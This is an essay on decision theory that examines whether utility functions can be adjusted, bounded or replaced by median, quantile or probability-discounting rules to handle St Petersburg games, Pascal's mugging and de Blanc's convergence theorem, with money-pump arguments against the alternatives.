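The claim that actual people have utility functions conflicts with the evidence that they violate the axioms. Other theories also approximate people's behaviour better. A weaker claim is that the theorem would correctly describe the mind of anyone who did satisfy the axioms. But nobody has met such a person, and she might have arrived at her preferences by a method that doesn't involve a utility function.

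The alternative is to make the claim true by defining "utility" as whatever number the theorem supplies. Then everyone who has utilities maximizes expected utility, and anyone who violates the axioms has no utilities, so the advice to maximize expected utility would apply only to people who already follow it.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the theorem to say what utilities are, but it isn't an argument that utilities don't exist. Meacham and Weisberg think utility is a refined version of the everyday notion of desire, and that finding out how well it works will take more psychological research.

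Realists can reply that choices are not the only evidence. Zynda thought that only the features shared by every representation are real, so an agent can think one thing more likely than another but not much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves out too much. People hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on a certain politician being an alien. They need longer to choose between two politicians, and the sizes of the differences in their confidence help to explain why. Strengths of desire might help to explain behaviour in a similar way. If the traveller only slightly prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, we would expect her to hesitate longer and to mind less if she gets the wrong ticket.

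The draft paper suggests that we may not need to choose between ordinary probabilities and Zynda's numbers, although simplicity is another reason to prefer ordinary probabilities. We normally add lengths, so a 2-metre plank and a 3-metre plank laid end to end measure 5 metres. We could instead label each length with 10 raised to the number of metres, and multiply the labels. The planks would then be labelled 100 and 1,000, and their combined length 100,000. We would have to rewrite every law of physics that mentions length, but the planks themselves would not change. Zynda's numbers are a similar relabelling. Each probability corresponds to exactly one degree of belief on his scale, and his rule undoes the change.

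The two descriptions of the commuter, by contrast, describe two different people, because no relabelling could turn both 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.5 and still tell them apart. To find out which one she is, we could ask whether a jam would surprise her, or whether she really enjoys the train more on clear days.

The traveller's squared utilities are harder to classify. If her choices are our only evidence of how much she wants Bangkok, the squares and square roots are just new notation. But if her hesitation or disappointment gives us a separate measure, a traveller who wants Bangkok quite strongly really differs from a more cautious one who wants it less.

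The realist reply therefore gives good reason to believe that some strengths of desire are real, but it does not show that they are precise enough to justify a figure like 0.75, or that people combine them by averaging.

### Restating the objection

Taken literally, "the utility function is not up for grabs" is too strict, since we can often change the function without changing anything about the agent. The objection should hold the agent's preferences fixed instead. The revised objection is that a procedure should serve the preferences an agent has, and that if we change our description of them only because the procedure gave bad advice, its better advice afterwards is no evidence that it serves her well.

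We should hold fixed the agent's ranking of sure outcomes, together with the judgements about gambles that she would make without knowing what the procedure recommends. Fixing only the ranking would leave her utilities almost completely open, as we saw with the cook's omelettes. If we instead fixed all her preferences, including her preference between any two gambles, there would be nothing left for a procedure to advise her about.

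The advice to maximize expected utility has a related ambiguity. Buchak notes that it can mean "given your utility function, maximize its expectation" or "be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize". An agent can follow the second instruction by changing what she wants. She may have good reasons to do so, but then the procedure has not helped her satisfy the preferences she gave up.

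On the realist view, nearly all of the original objection still holds. If the commuter's desire for the train has strength 7, then reporting it as 9 is false, even if the resulting advice is sensible. Realists will want to hold strengths of desire fixed as well as preferences.

If utilities only encode preferences, the agent may rewrite her utility function as she likes, as long as she adjusts the evaluation rule to match. But she can't change a preference and call it a change of notation. The disagreement between Yudkowsky and McGee then becomes a question about gambles. We should ask which chances of a longer life Yudkowsky would accept and what he would give up for them, rather than whether his love of life has an upper limit.

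If people instead have no stable utility function, the objection still applies to any stable preferences they do have, such as wanting a friend to be well and not merely to seem well. But it now also counts against insisting that an agent must have a complete utility function because expected utility theory needs one. Anyone who fills in her missing preferences for that reason is changing the agent to suit the procedure.

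If an agent partly decides what to value, she has more freedom than the objection first suggested. Where she has no settled preference, a new number cannot misrepresent one, and she may even let the procedure's recommendation influence her. The traveller could look at what follows from 0.75 and from 0.9, then decide that she is someone who wants Bangkok to degree 0.9. She would be entitled to act on that decision, but she could not cite the recommendation of Bangkok as a point in the procedure's favour, because she chose the number knowing it would lead to that recommendation.

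## Does bounding utility solve the problem of tiny chances of huge payoffs?

A bounded utility function never goes above some ceiling or below some floor. McGee thought a rational agent's utility function must be bounded, and the LessWrong commenter wanted a ceiling so that an agent could turn down the stranger's offer. A ceiling prevents several breakdowns of expected utility. To judge whether adding one corrects our description of the agent's values or replaces them with new ones, we need to know how high the ceiling should be and whether anything about the agent determines that height.

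### The St Petersburg game

The oldest of these breakdowns comes from a letter that the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli wrote in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the average prize:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The average payoff is therefore infinite. An agent who maximizes expected money should give everything she owns to play once, even though she has a seven in eight chance of winning $8 or less.

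If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed, a player with no other money would value the game at just $4. But logarithms have no upper bound, so larger prizes restore the problem. If the prizes are $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, their logarithms double at every step and the expected utility is infinite again. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces this point back at least to the mathematician Karl Menger in 1934.

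A ceiling on utility solves the problem whatever the prizes are. Suppose the prizes come in units of utility, and none can be worth more than 2^20 units, about a million. The first twenty terms of the sum are still 1 each, and all the later terms together add 1, so the game is worth 21. With a ceiling of 2^30, about a billion, it is worth 31, so the game's value depends little on the exact height of the ceiling.

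The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant, the Pasadena game, in which the prizes alternate between gains and losses. The terms of its average are 1, −½, ⅓, −¼ and so on, and they can add up to any number, depending on the order in which we add them. So the game has no expected value unless utility has a ceiling and a floor.

### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued in his wager, published in 1670, that eternal life with God has infinite value, so any chance that God exists is reason enough to seek it. Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky described in 2007, uses a finite number instead. A man in the street asks for $5 and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use his powers from outside the simulation we live in to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of 3 about 7.6 trillion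 levels high, and a fourth arrow makes the number far bigger still.

Believing him less the more people he threatens would work if the probability of his claim fell as fast as the number of people grew. But he can state the number, 3↑↑↑↑3, in six symbols. If we give simpler hypotheses higher probabilities, as many accounts of good reasoning recommend, a claim that short can't have a probability anywhere near as low as 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3.

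A floor on utility limits how bad his threats can be. If the worst possible outcome is a million times as bad as losing $5, the agent should refuse to pay unless she thinks paying reduces the chance of that outcome by more than one in a million. The position of the floor matters a great deal here, because a floor a thousand times lower would make her give in to threats that are a thousand times less likely.

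### De Blanc's theorem

The mugger may not even have to speak. An agent who gives some probability to every hypothesis must already consider that someone has such powers, and that less likely beings have greater ones. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) proved that if such an agent's utility is unbounded, the expected utility of every choice is undefined.

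De Blanc's agent considers every hypothesis about its environment that a computer program could express, and uses an algorithmic prior, which gives a positive probability to each hypothesis that fits what the agent has observed. For example, the prior might give the first program on a list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. Designs for ideal reasoners such as AIXI, a theoretical AI system that no real computer could run, use such priors. De Blanc showed that if a program can compute the agent's utility function, its expected utilities converge (settle on a finite value) if and only if that function is bounded. The proof has four steps.

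1. Put all programs in a numbered list. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the action the agent is considering.
2. B(n) rises above any function that a program can compute, and does so infinitely often. If some program could compute a function that always stayed ahead of B, another program could use it to produce an output larger than B allows, which is a contradiction.
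3. If utility is unbounded, we can turn each of these huge outputs into a hypothesis that fits the agent's observations and yields at least that much utility, or that much disutility. A fixed recipe does this, so the probabilities of the new hypotheses can't shrink faster than some function that a program can compute.
4. B therefore outruns the shrinking probabilities. Infinitely many hypotheses have a utility at least as large as one divided by their probability, so each contributes at least 1, or at most −1, to the sum. Such a sum never settles down.

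If utility stays between −M and M, on the other hand, expected utility does too, because the probabilities add up to one.

A second paper by de Blanc, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extended the result to agents that act repeatedly. If their utility has no upper or lower bound, every policy has an undefined expected utility. De Blanc then considered which assumption to give up. The agent could care about the world and not only about its own perceptions. His proof would then no longer apply, although a similar one might. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, or have a utility function that no program can compute, such as one that values a sequence of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that produces it. That function has no upper bound, but its expected utilities are finite. He wrote that the "simplest approach" may be a bounded utility function.

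That is a sensible way for a mathematician to choose an assumption, but it isn't evidence of what an agent wants. Someone who cares whether her friend is alive, and not just whether she believes it, already violates de Blanc's assumption about perceptions. She should correct that assumption before she considers bounding her utility.

Bounding utility also doesn't guarantee that there is a best option. Suppose an agent may press a button once, on any day it likes. Pressing it on day n has utility 1 − 1/n, and never pressing it has utility 0. No option has utility above 1, but whichever day the agent chooses, the next would have been better. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rules out a similar case by requiring continuity, which roughly means that histories that agree for long enough must have nearly equal utilities. This condition is harmless if it only limits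 which agents a theorem covers, but telling an agent whose values violate it to adopt it would substitute different values for the agent's own.

### How high should the ceiling be?

In *Against Expected Utility*, Houshalter objects that a ceiling on utility makes agents indifferent to large rewards. In the example, utility levels off so that saving 2,000 lives is only 0.001% better than saving 1,000, and the agent therefore won't risk 1,000 lives for a 99% chance of saving 2,000. Houshalter concludes that no change to the utility function could help, because a utility function doesn't depend on probability.

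One reader replied that Houshalter had tried only two utility functions: one with no ceiling, and one with a ceiling that was far too low. We can test this with the function

u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/k),

where n is the number of lives saved, e is about 2.718, and k is a positive number that we choose. Utility starts at 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it. The first life adds about 1/k, so k tells us roughly how many times better than saving one life the best possible outcome is.

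If k is 200, saving 1,000 lives for certain is worth 0.993. A 99% chance of saving 2,000 is worth 0.99 × 0.99995, or 0.990, so the agent refuses the gamble, as Houshalter feared. If k is 1,000,000, the certain option is worth about 0.0010 and the gamble about 0.0020, so the agent takes the gamble. The agent's choice changes when k is about 218. With k at 1,000,000, the agent can still resist a mugger. Nothing he offers can be worth more than 1, so a chance p of it is worth at most p. Giving up one life lowers utility by about 0.000001, so the agent refuses to give one up for any chance below about one in a million.

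So the reply is right about Houshalter's example, but the agent still refuses the same kind of gamble when the numbers are larger. When k is a million, it prefers 5 million lives for certain to a 99% chance of 10 million. The table shows what happens if we raise k again.

| k | 1,000 lives, or a 99% chance of 2,000? | 5 million lives, or a 99% chance of 10 million? | Smallest chance worth giving up one life for |
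|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 for certain | 5 million for certain | about 1 in 200 |
| 1 million | the gamble | 5 million for certain | about 1 in a million |
| 1 trillion | the gamble | the gamble | about 1 in a trillion |

The agent in the last row would value the stranger's one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion lives about as much as saving one life. The stranger asks for only $100, so the agent would presumably pay him. The commenter proposed a ceiling to avoid this result.

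The same k therefore determines both how large a reward can be before the agent stops taking good risks for more, and how small a chance the agent will act on. Other bounded curves would change the details but have the same problem. An agent that always accepted a 99% chance of doubling the number of lives saved would need its utility to rise by at least 1% with each doubling, and enough doublings would exceed any bound.

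### What could determine the ceiling?

We could try to measure k by asking about ordinary choices. Suppose the agent can save 1,000 people for certain or take some chance of saving 2,000. If it requires at least a 60% chance, k is about 2,500. If it requires 50.1%, k is about 250,000, and if it requires 50.01%, k is about 2.5 million. An agent for whom every life counts equally requires exactly 50%, and no value of k fits it. Hardly anyone could tell which of the last three percentages is their own threshold. These estimates also assume a particular shape for the utility curve, which could instead be almost straight up to 2,000 lives and then bend at any later point.

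*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong post, uses introspection to argue for bounded utility. Its author imagines improving a utopia and finds that each improvement seems to matter less than the last. If the author cared only about the number of paper clips, there would be no such levelling off, because one could always add more. A reader asked how anyone could locate the bound. If it is low enough to matter in practice, it looks like scope insensitivity, a failure to respond to the size of numbers. If it is astronomically high, it makes no practical difference. The author placed it very high, above any realistic hope for humanity but not wildly above. That may be an honest report, but a bound that high offers much less protection against muggers than one at a million lives.

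*Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* summarizes the economist Robert Aumann's argument that utility has an upper limit. If it had none, then for any chance, however small, there would be a prize so good that we should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, and die at once if we lost. Most people would presumably refuse, whatever the prize. If someone refuses every prize at odds of one in a million, and death counts as zero, then no prize can be worth more than a million times as much to her as a long and happy life.

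This is the right sort of evidence, because she can give her answer before she knows what any theory recommends. But she might also refuse because she doesn't want to stake her life on a tiny chance, even though she thinks some prizes are good enough. If utilities only encode preferences, the two explanations are equivalent as long as we keep to expected utility. A realist would say that under the second explanation the problem is in the evaluation rule, and that a ceiling on utility would misrepresent how much she wants the prize.

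### Do the axioms require a ceiling?

The best argument that a ceiling on utility is more than a convenience comes from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The theorem, as we stated it, covers gambles with finitely many outcomes and allows unbounded utility. But if we also apply the axioms to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, they rule out unbounded utility.

If utility is unbounded, someone could build a St Petersburg game with prizes in utility. The game is better than a sure 10 units, which is better than nothing, so Continuity requires some mixture of the game and nothing to be exactly as good as the 10 units. But even a one-in-a-million chance of playing is too good. If the game stops after 11 million tosses, it is worth 11 million units, so that chance of playing it is worth 11. The same argument works for any smaller chance above zero if we allow more tosses, and a zero chance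 is worth nothing. No mixture is exactly as good as the 10 units, so Continuity fails. Beckstead and Thomas find this point in 1965 work by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Savage's axioms also imply bounded utility, because they cover every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including assignments that amount to St Petersburg games.

McGee reaches the same conclusion with a Dutch book, an argument from betting losses. In a simplified version, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the agent can accept a series of bets on when that happens, with stakes in units of utility.

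| | Tails on toss 1 (chance 1/2) | Toss 2 (1/4) | Toss 3 (1/8) | Toss 4 (1/16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −1 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | −4 | +9 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +21 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −22 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each bet has positive expected value for the agent. The first is worth −½ + ¾ = ¼, the second ⅛, and so on. But if she accepts the whole infinite series, she loses one unit whatever happens. The stakes have to keep growing (bet 4 pays 45 units if tails first comes up on toss 5), so nobody could offer the series to an agent with bounded utility.

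Only a bounded utility function can represent the preferences of an agent who accepts the axioms for infinite gambles. The bound therefore follows from her preferences, whether or not she has considered tiny chances of huge payoffs, and isn't something she adds to make expected utility theory work.

It is less clear whether we should accept the axioms for infinite gambles. McGee admitted that nobody can make infinitely many bets, but thought it would be surprising if our rationality depended on having only finitely many choices to make. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* compared his argument to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to be plus infinity if we group the numbers one way and minus infinity if we group them another. Mathematicians conclude that the series has no sum, not that there is a largest number.

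In the post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano showed that unbounded utility conflicts with other plausible rules for infinite gambles. One reply attributes the conflict to the combination of utilities and probabilities, rather than to the utilities alone. Unbounded utility causes no trouble if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. For example, suppose each planet is worth one unit of utility, and the chance that there are exactly n planets is 1/2^n. Utility has no upper limit, but the expected utility is 2. Combining finitely many gambles of this kind also never produces an infinite expected utility.

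This would let an agent keep an unbounded utility function and satisfy the original axioms. But she would have to believe that large universes are extraordinarily unlikely, and de Blanc's theorem shows that an algorithmic prior doesn't make them that unlikely. If she adopted this belief only to make her expected utility sums converge, she would be like the patient who picked a prior to get the diagnosis he wanted.

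Even if the axioms are right, they imply only that utility has some upper bound. Any bound avoids the problems raised by the St Petersburg game and de Blanc's theorem. But to resist a mugger, the agent needs a fairly low bound, which the axioms don't guarantee.

### Do lives matter equally however many there are?

Many people think that saving one more life is just as good when we have already saved a million as when we have saved none. A ceiling on utility contradicts this. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) similarly points out that if we make every expected value finite, we can no longer say that a new happy life adds the same value no matter how many others there would be.

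A defender of bounded utility can reply that utility is different from value. Perhaps each life is equally valuable, and an agent's utility function levels off only because she dislikes risk. Beckstead and Thomas accept that this is consistent, but they think her dislike of risk would have to be implausibly strong. Suppose 10 billion extra years of happy life would take her very close to the upper bound on her utility. One coin toss gives her those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives her 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Her utility function tells her to choose the first, because avoiding the extra second of misery adds more utility than all the extra happy years.

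A lower bound on utility seems even harder to defend than an upper bound. An additional year of suffering is not obviously less bad because many years came before it. Yet without a lower bound, a mugger can threaten a huge loss instead of promising a huge gain.

Some theorists still value lives equally but change the number system used to measure utility. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) considers three coin tosses that all give infinite utility on heads. On tails, the first gives nothing, the second gives 10,000 units and the third takes away 10,000. The second is the best and the third the worst, but all three have infinite expected utility in ordinary arithmetic. Surreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes, can rank them correctly. This change is easy to reconcile with the objection, because it describes preferences the agent already had. But it does not stop tiny chances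 from dominating her choices. According to *Evaluating the Infinite*, which uses a similar system, any ordinary positive chance of a large enough infinite reward is better than the St Petersburg game.

### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty is not peculiar to expected utility. Their example resembles the Lifespan Dilemma: a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil repeatedly offers ten times as many years for a 0.1% reduction in her chance of getting them. After 50,000 trades, that chance is less than one in 10^21. Any theory of how to value such tickets must have at least one of three features:

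- It is timid: it sometimes refuses a tiny reduction in the chance of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes.
- It is reckless: it gives up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough.
- It is non-transitive: it ranks each ticket above the one before, but not the last above the first.

For an agent who maximizes expected utility, the first two correspond to having a ceiling on utility and having none. Without a ceiling, there is always a prize more than a trillion times as good as the sure thing, so the agent prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of that prize.

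Timid agents turn down some very good offers. Suppose a machine will save 1,000 people if someone draws a winning ticket, which has a 10% chance. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000, but the new machine fails one time in a hundred and then saves only 999. Next she offers a machine that saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails, and so on. Every step looks like an improvement. With k at 200, our agent accepts the first offer and refuses the second, because it cares more about one life if the machine fails than about 90,000 lives if it works, even though failure is far less likely.

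A timid agent's choices can also depend on people it can't affect. Suppose 30 million people will exist in another galaxy if a certain event happens. The agent can either arrange for 3 × 10^19 people to exist here if that event happens, or arrange for 30 million people to exist here if a different event happens that is two trillion times less likely. If k is a million and we count lives created instead of lives saved, the agent chooses the second option. In the first event, the distant people would already bring the agent's utility so close to its ceiling that 3 × 10^19 more people would add almost nothing.

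In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) was not persuaded by the argument from distant people. The argument relies on the general principle that we should be able to compare our options without considering what they leave unaffected. Russell found that this principle is also inconsistent with fanaticism, which roughly means recklessness. So the case of the distant galaxy counts against ceilings on utility, but it doesn't show that an agent without a ceiling would do better.

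Reckless agents have to reject the very plausible rule that one gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. Whatever a reckless agent wins in a St Petersburg game, she will want to exchange it for a fresh game, even though the fresh game is no better than the one she has just played. She will also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are nearly certain that infinite rewards are impossible. If these descendants were reckless, they would probably still spend almost everything on looking for one instead of building a utopia.

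An agent who is unsure of her values may be unable to keep her utility bounded. Suppose she is almost certain that her concern for others levels off, but thinks it just possible that every life counts equally. Some philosophers think she should treat this like any other uncertainty and maximize expected utility. If she does, and also accepts every comparison on which the two views agree, her overall utility function must be a weighted sum of the two. That sum is unbounded however small the weight on the second view, so she will still chase tiny chances of huge payoffs. To avoid this, she would have to use some rule other than expected utility for doubts about her own values.

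## What does it cost to change the decision rule instead?

An agent can refuse the mugger without changing her values by changing how she scores gambles. Houshalter, who rejected ceilings on utility, recommended this in *Against Expected Utility*. LessWrong members have suggested replacing the average with the median, an average of several points in the distribution, or an average that leaves out tiny probabilities. An agent can refuse a mugger under any of these rules, but they also lead to some bad choices about ordinary dangers, and all three violate the independence axiom.

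### Median utility

The median of a gamble is the outcome at which the running total of probabilities reaches one half, counting from worst to best. Houshalter would rather choose whatever does best in most of the ways an agent's life could go, and argues for the median on that basis. The usual defence of expected utility is that it does best over an endless series of bets, where good and bad luck cancel out, but Houshalter replies that nobody makes infinitely many bets.

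If she pays the stranger who promises to save a quadrillion lives, her median outcome is losing $100 and saving nobody. He can't change this by promising more lives. The median also gives an answer in the St Petersburg game, where it is $2.

The median should also appeal to anyone who objects to tampering with utilities. Stuart Armstrong points out in *Median utility rather than mean?* (2015) that it requires only a ranking of the outcomes. Squaring the traveller's utilities changed which option expected utility favoured, but it wouldn't change any median choice. So an agent who uses the median can't adjust her utilities to get the recommendation she wants unless she reverses her ranking of two sure outcomes.

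The drawback is that an agent who compares only middle outcomes doesn't consider how much worse one outcome is than another. Suppose someone offers her $10 to do a stunt with a 49% chance of killing her. Death is the worst outcome but has less than half the probability, so the middle outcome is that she is alive and $10 richer. She prefers that to being alive without the $10, so she accepts. If the chance of death were 51%, the middle outcome would be death, and she would refuse even a billion dollars.

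Armstrong replies that the agent should apply the median to a single "ultra-choice" among policies that cover her whole life, rather than to each decision separately. Take a bet that costs $1 and pays $3 with a 40% chance. It gains 20 cents on average, but its median result is a loss of $1, so she would refuse it on its own. If she expects 100 such bets, the median number of wins under a policy of taking them all is 40. Her median gain is then 40 × $3 − $100 = $20, the same as the mean.

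This happens because the median of any gamble lies within one standard deviation (a measure of spread) of its mean. For 100 of these bets, the standard deviation is about $15 and the mean gain is $20. For 10,000 bets, the standard deviation is about $147 and the mean gain is $2,000, so the two rules can hardly lead to different choices.

Dangers are harder to average out. Suppose she will make 3,000 car journeys, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash that would kill her if she wasn't wearing a seat belt. If she never wears one, her lifetime chance of dying this way is about 26%, so if she considers only seat belts, the median policy is never to wear one. But she will also face other dangers, such as crossing roads and climbing ladders. If there are 30,000 such dangers in all and she takes no precautions, she will almost certainly die of one of them. To bring that chance below 50%, she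 has to guard against about 23,000 of them. An agent who maximizes expected utility would guard against them all. The two agents therefore behave similarly, but the median agent still accepts a chance of death just below 50%.

Armstrong admits this and adds injuries to the example. Injuries are more common than deaths, so if she keeps the chance of any injury below one half, her chance of death should be much lower. A commenter answered that this works only if the same precautions prevent both. If one policy has a 49% chance of a light injury, another has a 49% chance of death, and everything else is the same, the medians are equal and she is indifferent between them.

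The commenter's best example was house insurance. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fire will destroy her $300,000 house, and that insuring it for life costs $2,000. Insurance is a bargain, since the average loss from fire is $3,000. But a fire would put her in the worse half of her possible lives with or without insurance. The payout can't affect the median, while the premium lowers it, so she doesn't buy insurance.

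Armstrong's answer was again to consider all her financial decisions together. That works for phone insurance, because most people break several phones and the cost shows up in a typical life. It doesn't work for disasters that most people never experience, which are the ones people most want to insure against. Armstrong also suggested adding imaginary decisions to the policy, so that rare disasters would count for more. But an agent who adds them until she gets the advice she wants is adjusting the problem much as she would by adjusting her utilities. The commenter also asked why we shouldn't just use expected utility, if the median is defended as an approximation to it.

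### The mean of quantiles

*Mean of quantiles*, which Armstrong posted the next day, proposes a compromise between the median and the mean. The agent scores a gamble by averaging its utilities at the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile, the three points that divide the probability into four equal parts. More generally, she can divide the probability into n equal parts and average the utilities at the n − 1 points between them. If n is 2, this is the median. As n grows, the points cover the distribution more evenly and the average approaches the mean, if the mean exists.

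When n is 4, the agent refuses the stunt with a 49% chance of death, because the lower quartile is now death and counts for a third of the score. She still accepts a 24% chance of death for $10, because death then falls below the lower quartile. When n is 100, she accepts any chance of death below 1%, and when n is a million, any chance below one in a million.

The same number, n, also determines how she treats muggers. A reward counts only if its probability is more than 1/n. If n is a million, she ignores the stranger's one-in-a-trillion chance but gives in to a mugger whose story has a two-in-a-million chance of being true, if he promises enough. Armstrong notes that for large enough n she will pay Pascal's mugger too. In the last section, k played a similar double role for ceilings on utility, but it limited how large a reward could be before the agent lost interest. This rule sets no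 limit on the size of a reward that is likely enough, which is closer to what Houshalter wanted.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Kaj Sotala suggests a way to decide which probabilities are too small to matter. Suppose someone offers to create 10^100 happy lives, with a 1 in 10^21 chance of success. An agent who accepted one such offer every second for 60 years would accept about 1.9 billion, and the chance that any of them would succeed is about 2 in a trillion. The argument that maximizing expected utility gives the best results in the long run doesn't apply to her, because her life is far too short. Sotala therefore suggests that she ignore an event's probability if she would expect the event to happen less than once over all the times she could face it.

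This cutoff is too high. Most people can expect less than one fatal car crash in their lives, so under this rule they would never wear seat belts. Sotala considered replacing "once" with a smaller number for more cautious agents, but did not know how to choose it. With any sharp cutoff, a tiny difference in how often something happens can also greatly change what an agent does. Someone who will live for 80 years would ignore a catastrophe that happens every 80.01 years on average, but might devote her life to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years.

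A commenter on Sotala's post described a lottery for exploiting people who ignore chances of 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand people take tickets. Everyone receives $1 except one person, chosen at random, who pays $20,000. They all think they are getting a free dollar, and the organiser makes $10,001.

The most serious problem is that the advice depends on how we describe the danger. Suppose a cliff path has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a walker, and she ignores any chance below 1 in 1,000,000. The danger is ten times her threshold, so she should take it seriously. But it comes from twenty crumbling stretches, each with a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of killing her. If she considers them separately, each is below the threshold, so she ignores them all and treats the path as safe, even though the total danger is the same.

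*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about looking both ways before crossing a road. We could dismiss the danger at each crossing, but the habit is clearly worthwhile over a lifetime. The post also notes that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or act to prevent them. If they are right, the threshold has to be lower than one in a million.

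We could avoid the trouble with the cliff path by cutting off the ends of the distribution instead of dropping individual events. The agent discards the best millionth and the worst millionth of the probability and averages the rest. How she divides up the danger no longer matters, because the twenty ways of dying are all at the bottom of the distribution, and nine tenths of their combined probability remains after the cut. But this works only if she evaluates the whole walk at once. If she decides about each stretch when she reaches it, she discards the danger every time. So this rule, like the median, needs a way of making plans.

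### How to pump money from an agent who violates independence

In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) shows that ignoring small probabilities violates both Independence and Continuity, and that others can exploit agents who do it. Consider an agent who values every dollar equally and ignores chances below one in a million. She would rather have a lottery ticket with a 1 in 500,000 chance of $1 billion, which she values at $2,000, than $1,000 in cash. Now suppose she gets whichever prize she chooses only if two coins both land heads. The ticket then gives her a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of the billion, which she ignores, while a one-in-four chance of $1,000 is worth $250 to her. She now prefers the cash, which violates Independence.

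A dealer can use this to take her money.

1. She has a voucher for the ticket, valid only if both coins land heads. The dealer offers to change the prize to $1,000 in cash for a $10 fee. She thinks the old voucher is worth nothing and the new one $250, so she pays.
2. The dealer tosses the coins. If either lands tails, she gets no prize and has lost $10.
3. If both land heads, she has $1,000. The dealer offers her the ticket for $1,010. Its chance of winning is now above her threshold and she values it at $2,000, so she buys it.

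| | Both coins land heads | At least one lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses both trades | the ticket | nothing |
| She accepts both trades | the ticket, less $20 | a loss of $10 |

The agent ends up worse off however the coins land. Rabinowicz notes that in arguments of this kind the exploiter knows no more than the agent does. This dealer can't predict the coins, so the agent has lost money because of her own preferences.

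An agent who ranks gambles by their median payoff has the same weakness. She prefers a 60% chance of $1,000 to a sure $500, because the gamble's median is $1,000. If she has only a 70% chance of receiving the option she picks, the options become a 42% chance of $1,000, with a median of zero, and a 70% chance of $500, with a median of $500, so her preference reverses.

Expected utility avoids the problem because an average of averages is an average. If an agent will value the ticket at $2,000 after two heads, she values the voucher at a quarter of that, $500, before the toss, so she never wants to exchange it for a quarter of $1,000.

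### Foresight and commitment

The agent in our example was naive because she didn't consider what she would do later. A sophisticated agent predicts her later choices and plans around them. She refuses the first trade because she sees that she would buy the ticket back after two heads, so the trade would only cost her money.

The dealer can change his offer. Suppose he gives her the $1,000 voucher, along with a free right to exchange the cash for the ticket if both coins land heads. She predicts that she would use this right, so in effect she has a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of a billion dollars, which she thinks is worth nothing. She would therefore pay $10 to cancel the right and keep a voucher worth $250, even though she could have kept it for free by not using the right. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson similarly argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that foresight blocks only the standard kind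 of pump.

A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and carries it out even if she would later prefer something else. In the original example, her best plan is to pay $10 for the cash voucher and then keep the cash. She loses $10 if either coin lands tails and gains $990 if both land heads, so she avoids a sure loss. Houshalter had this kind of solution in mind when arguing that an agent who picks the policy with the best median can be consistent without the independence axiom.

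If she is resolute, she must sometimes act against her present preferences. After two heads she has $1,000 and can buy a ticket that she values at $2,000, but her plan was not to buy it. She knew from the start that the coins might land this way. Defenders of resolute choice say that her plan and her present preferences don't have to agree, because she made the plan by evaluating the whole gamble, including the cases where a coin landed tails, and is now evaluating only one part of it. Their critics ask why she should care about cases that can no longer happen. Gustafsson thinks the problems with being resolute become clear once we spell out the approach. Kosonen concludes that the money pump makes it less plausible that we should ignore small probabilities.

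She also has to foresee the dealer's offers. If he turns up unexpectedly after the coins have landed, her plan doesn't cover his offers, and she must either improvise or work out what she would have planned if she had known. Armstrong's ultra-choice is the extreme case, since the agent has to list every policy she could follow for the rest of her life.

Houshalter also thought that an agent who chooses policies would take one box in Newcomb's problem, because that is the best policy. But using the median and sticking to plans don't imply one-boxing. If the agent first considers the problem while standing in front of the boxes, and counts only what her choice can cause, her best policy is still to take both. She takes one box if she could choose her policy before the predictor acted, or if she treats the prediction as varying with her decision.

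### Which scoring rules fit with which ways of planning?

A 2026 LessWrong post argues that we can call a scoring rule coherent or incoherent only after specifying which probabilities the agent uses when she supposes that she performs an act, and how her choices at different times fit together. The post relies on several published theorems and on two results from its appendix, which its author describes as unverified and partly AI-generated.

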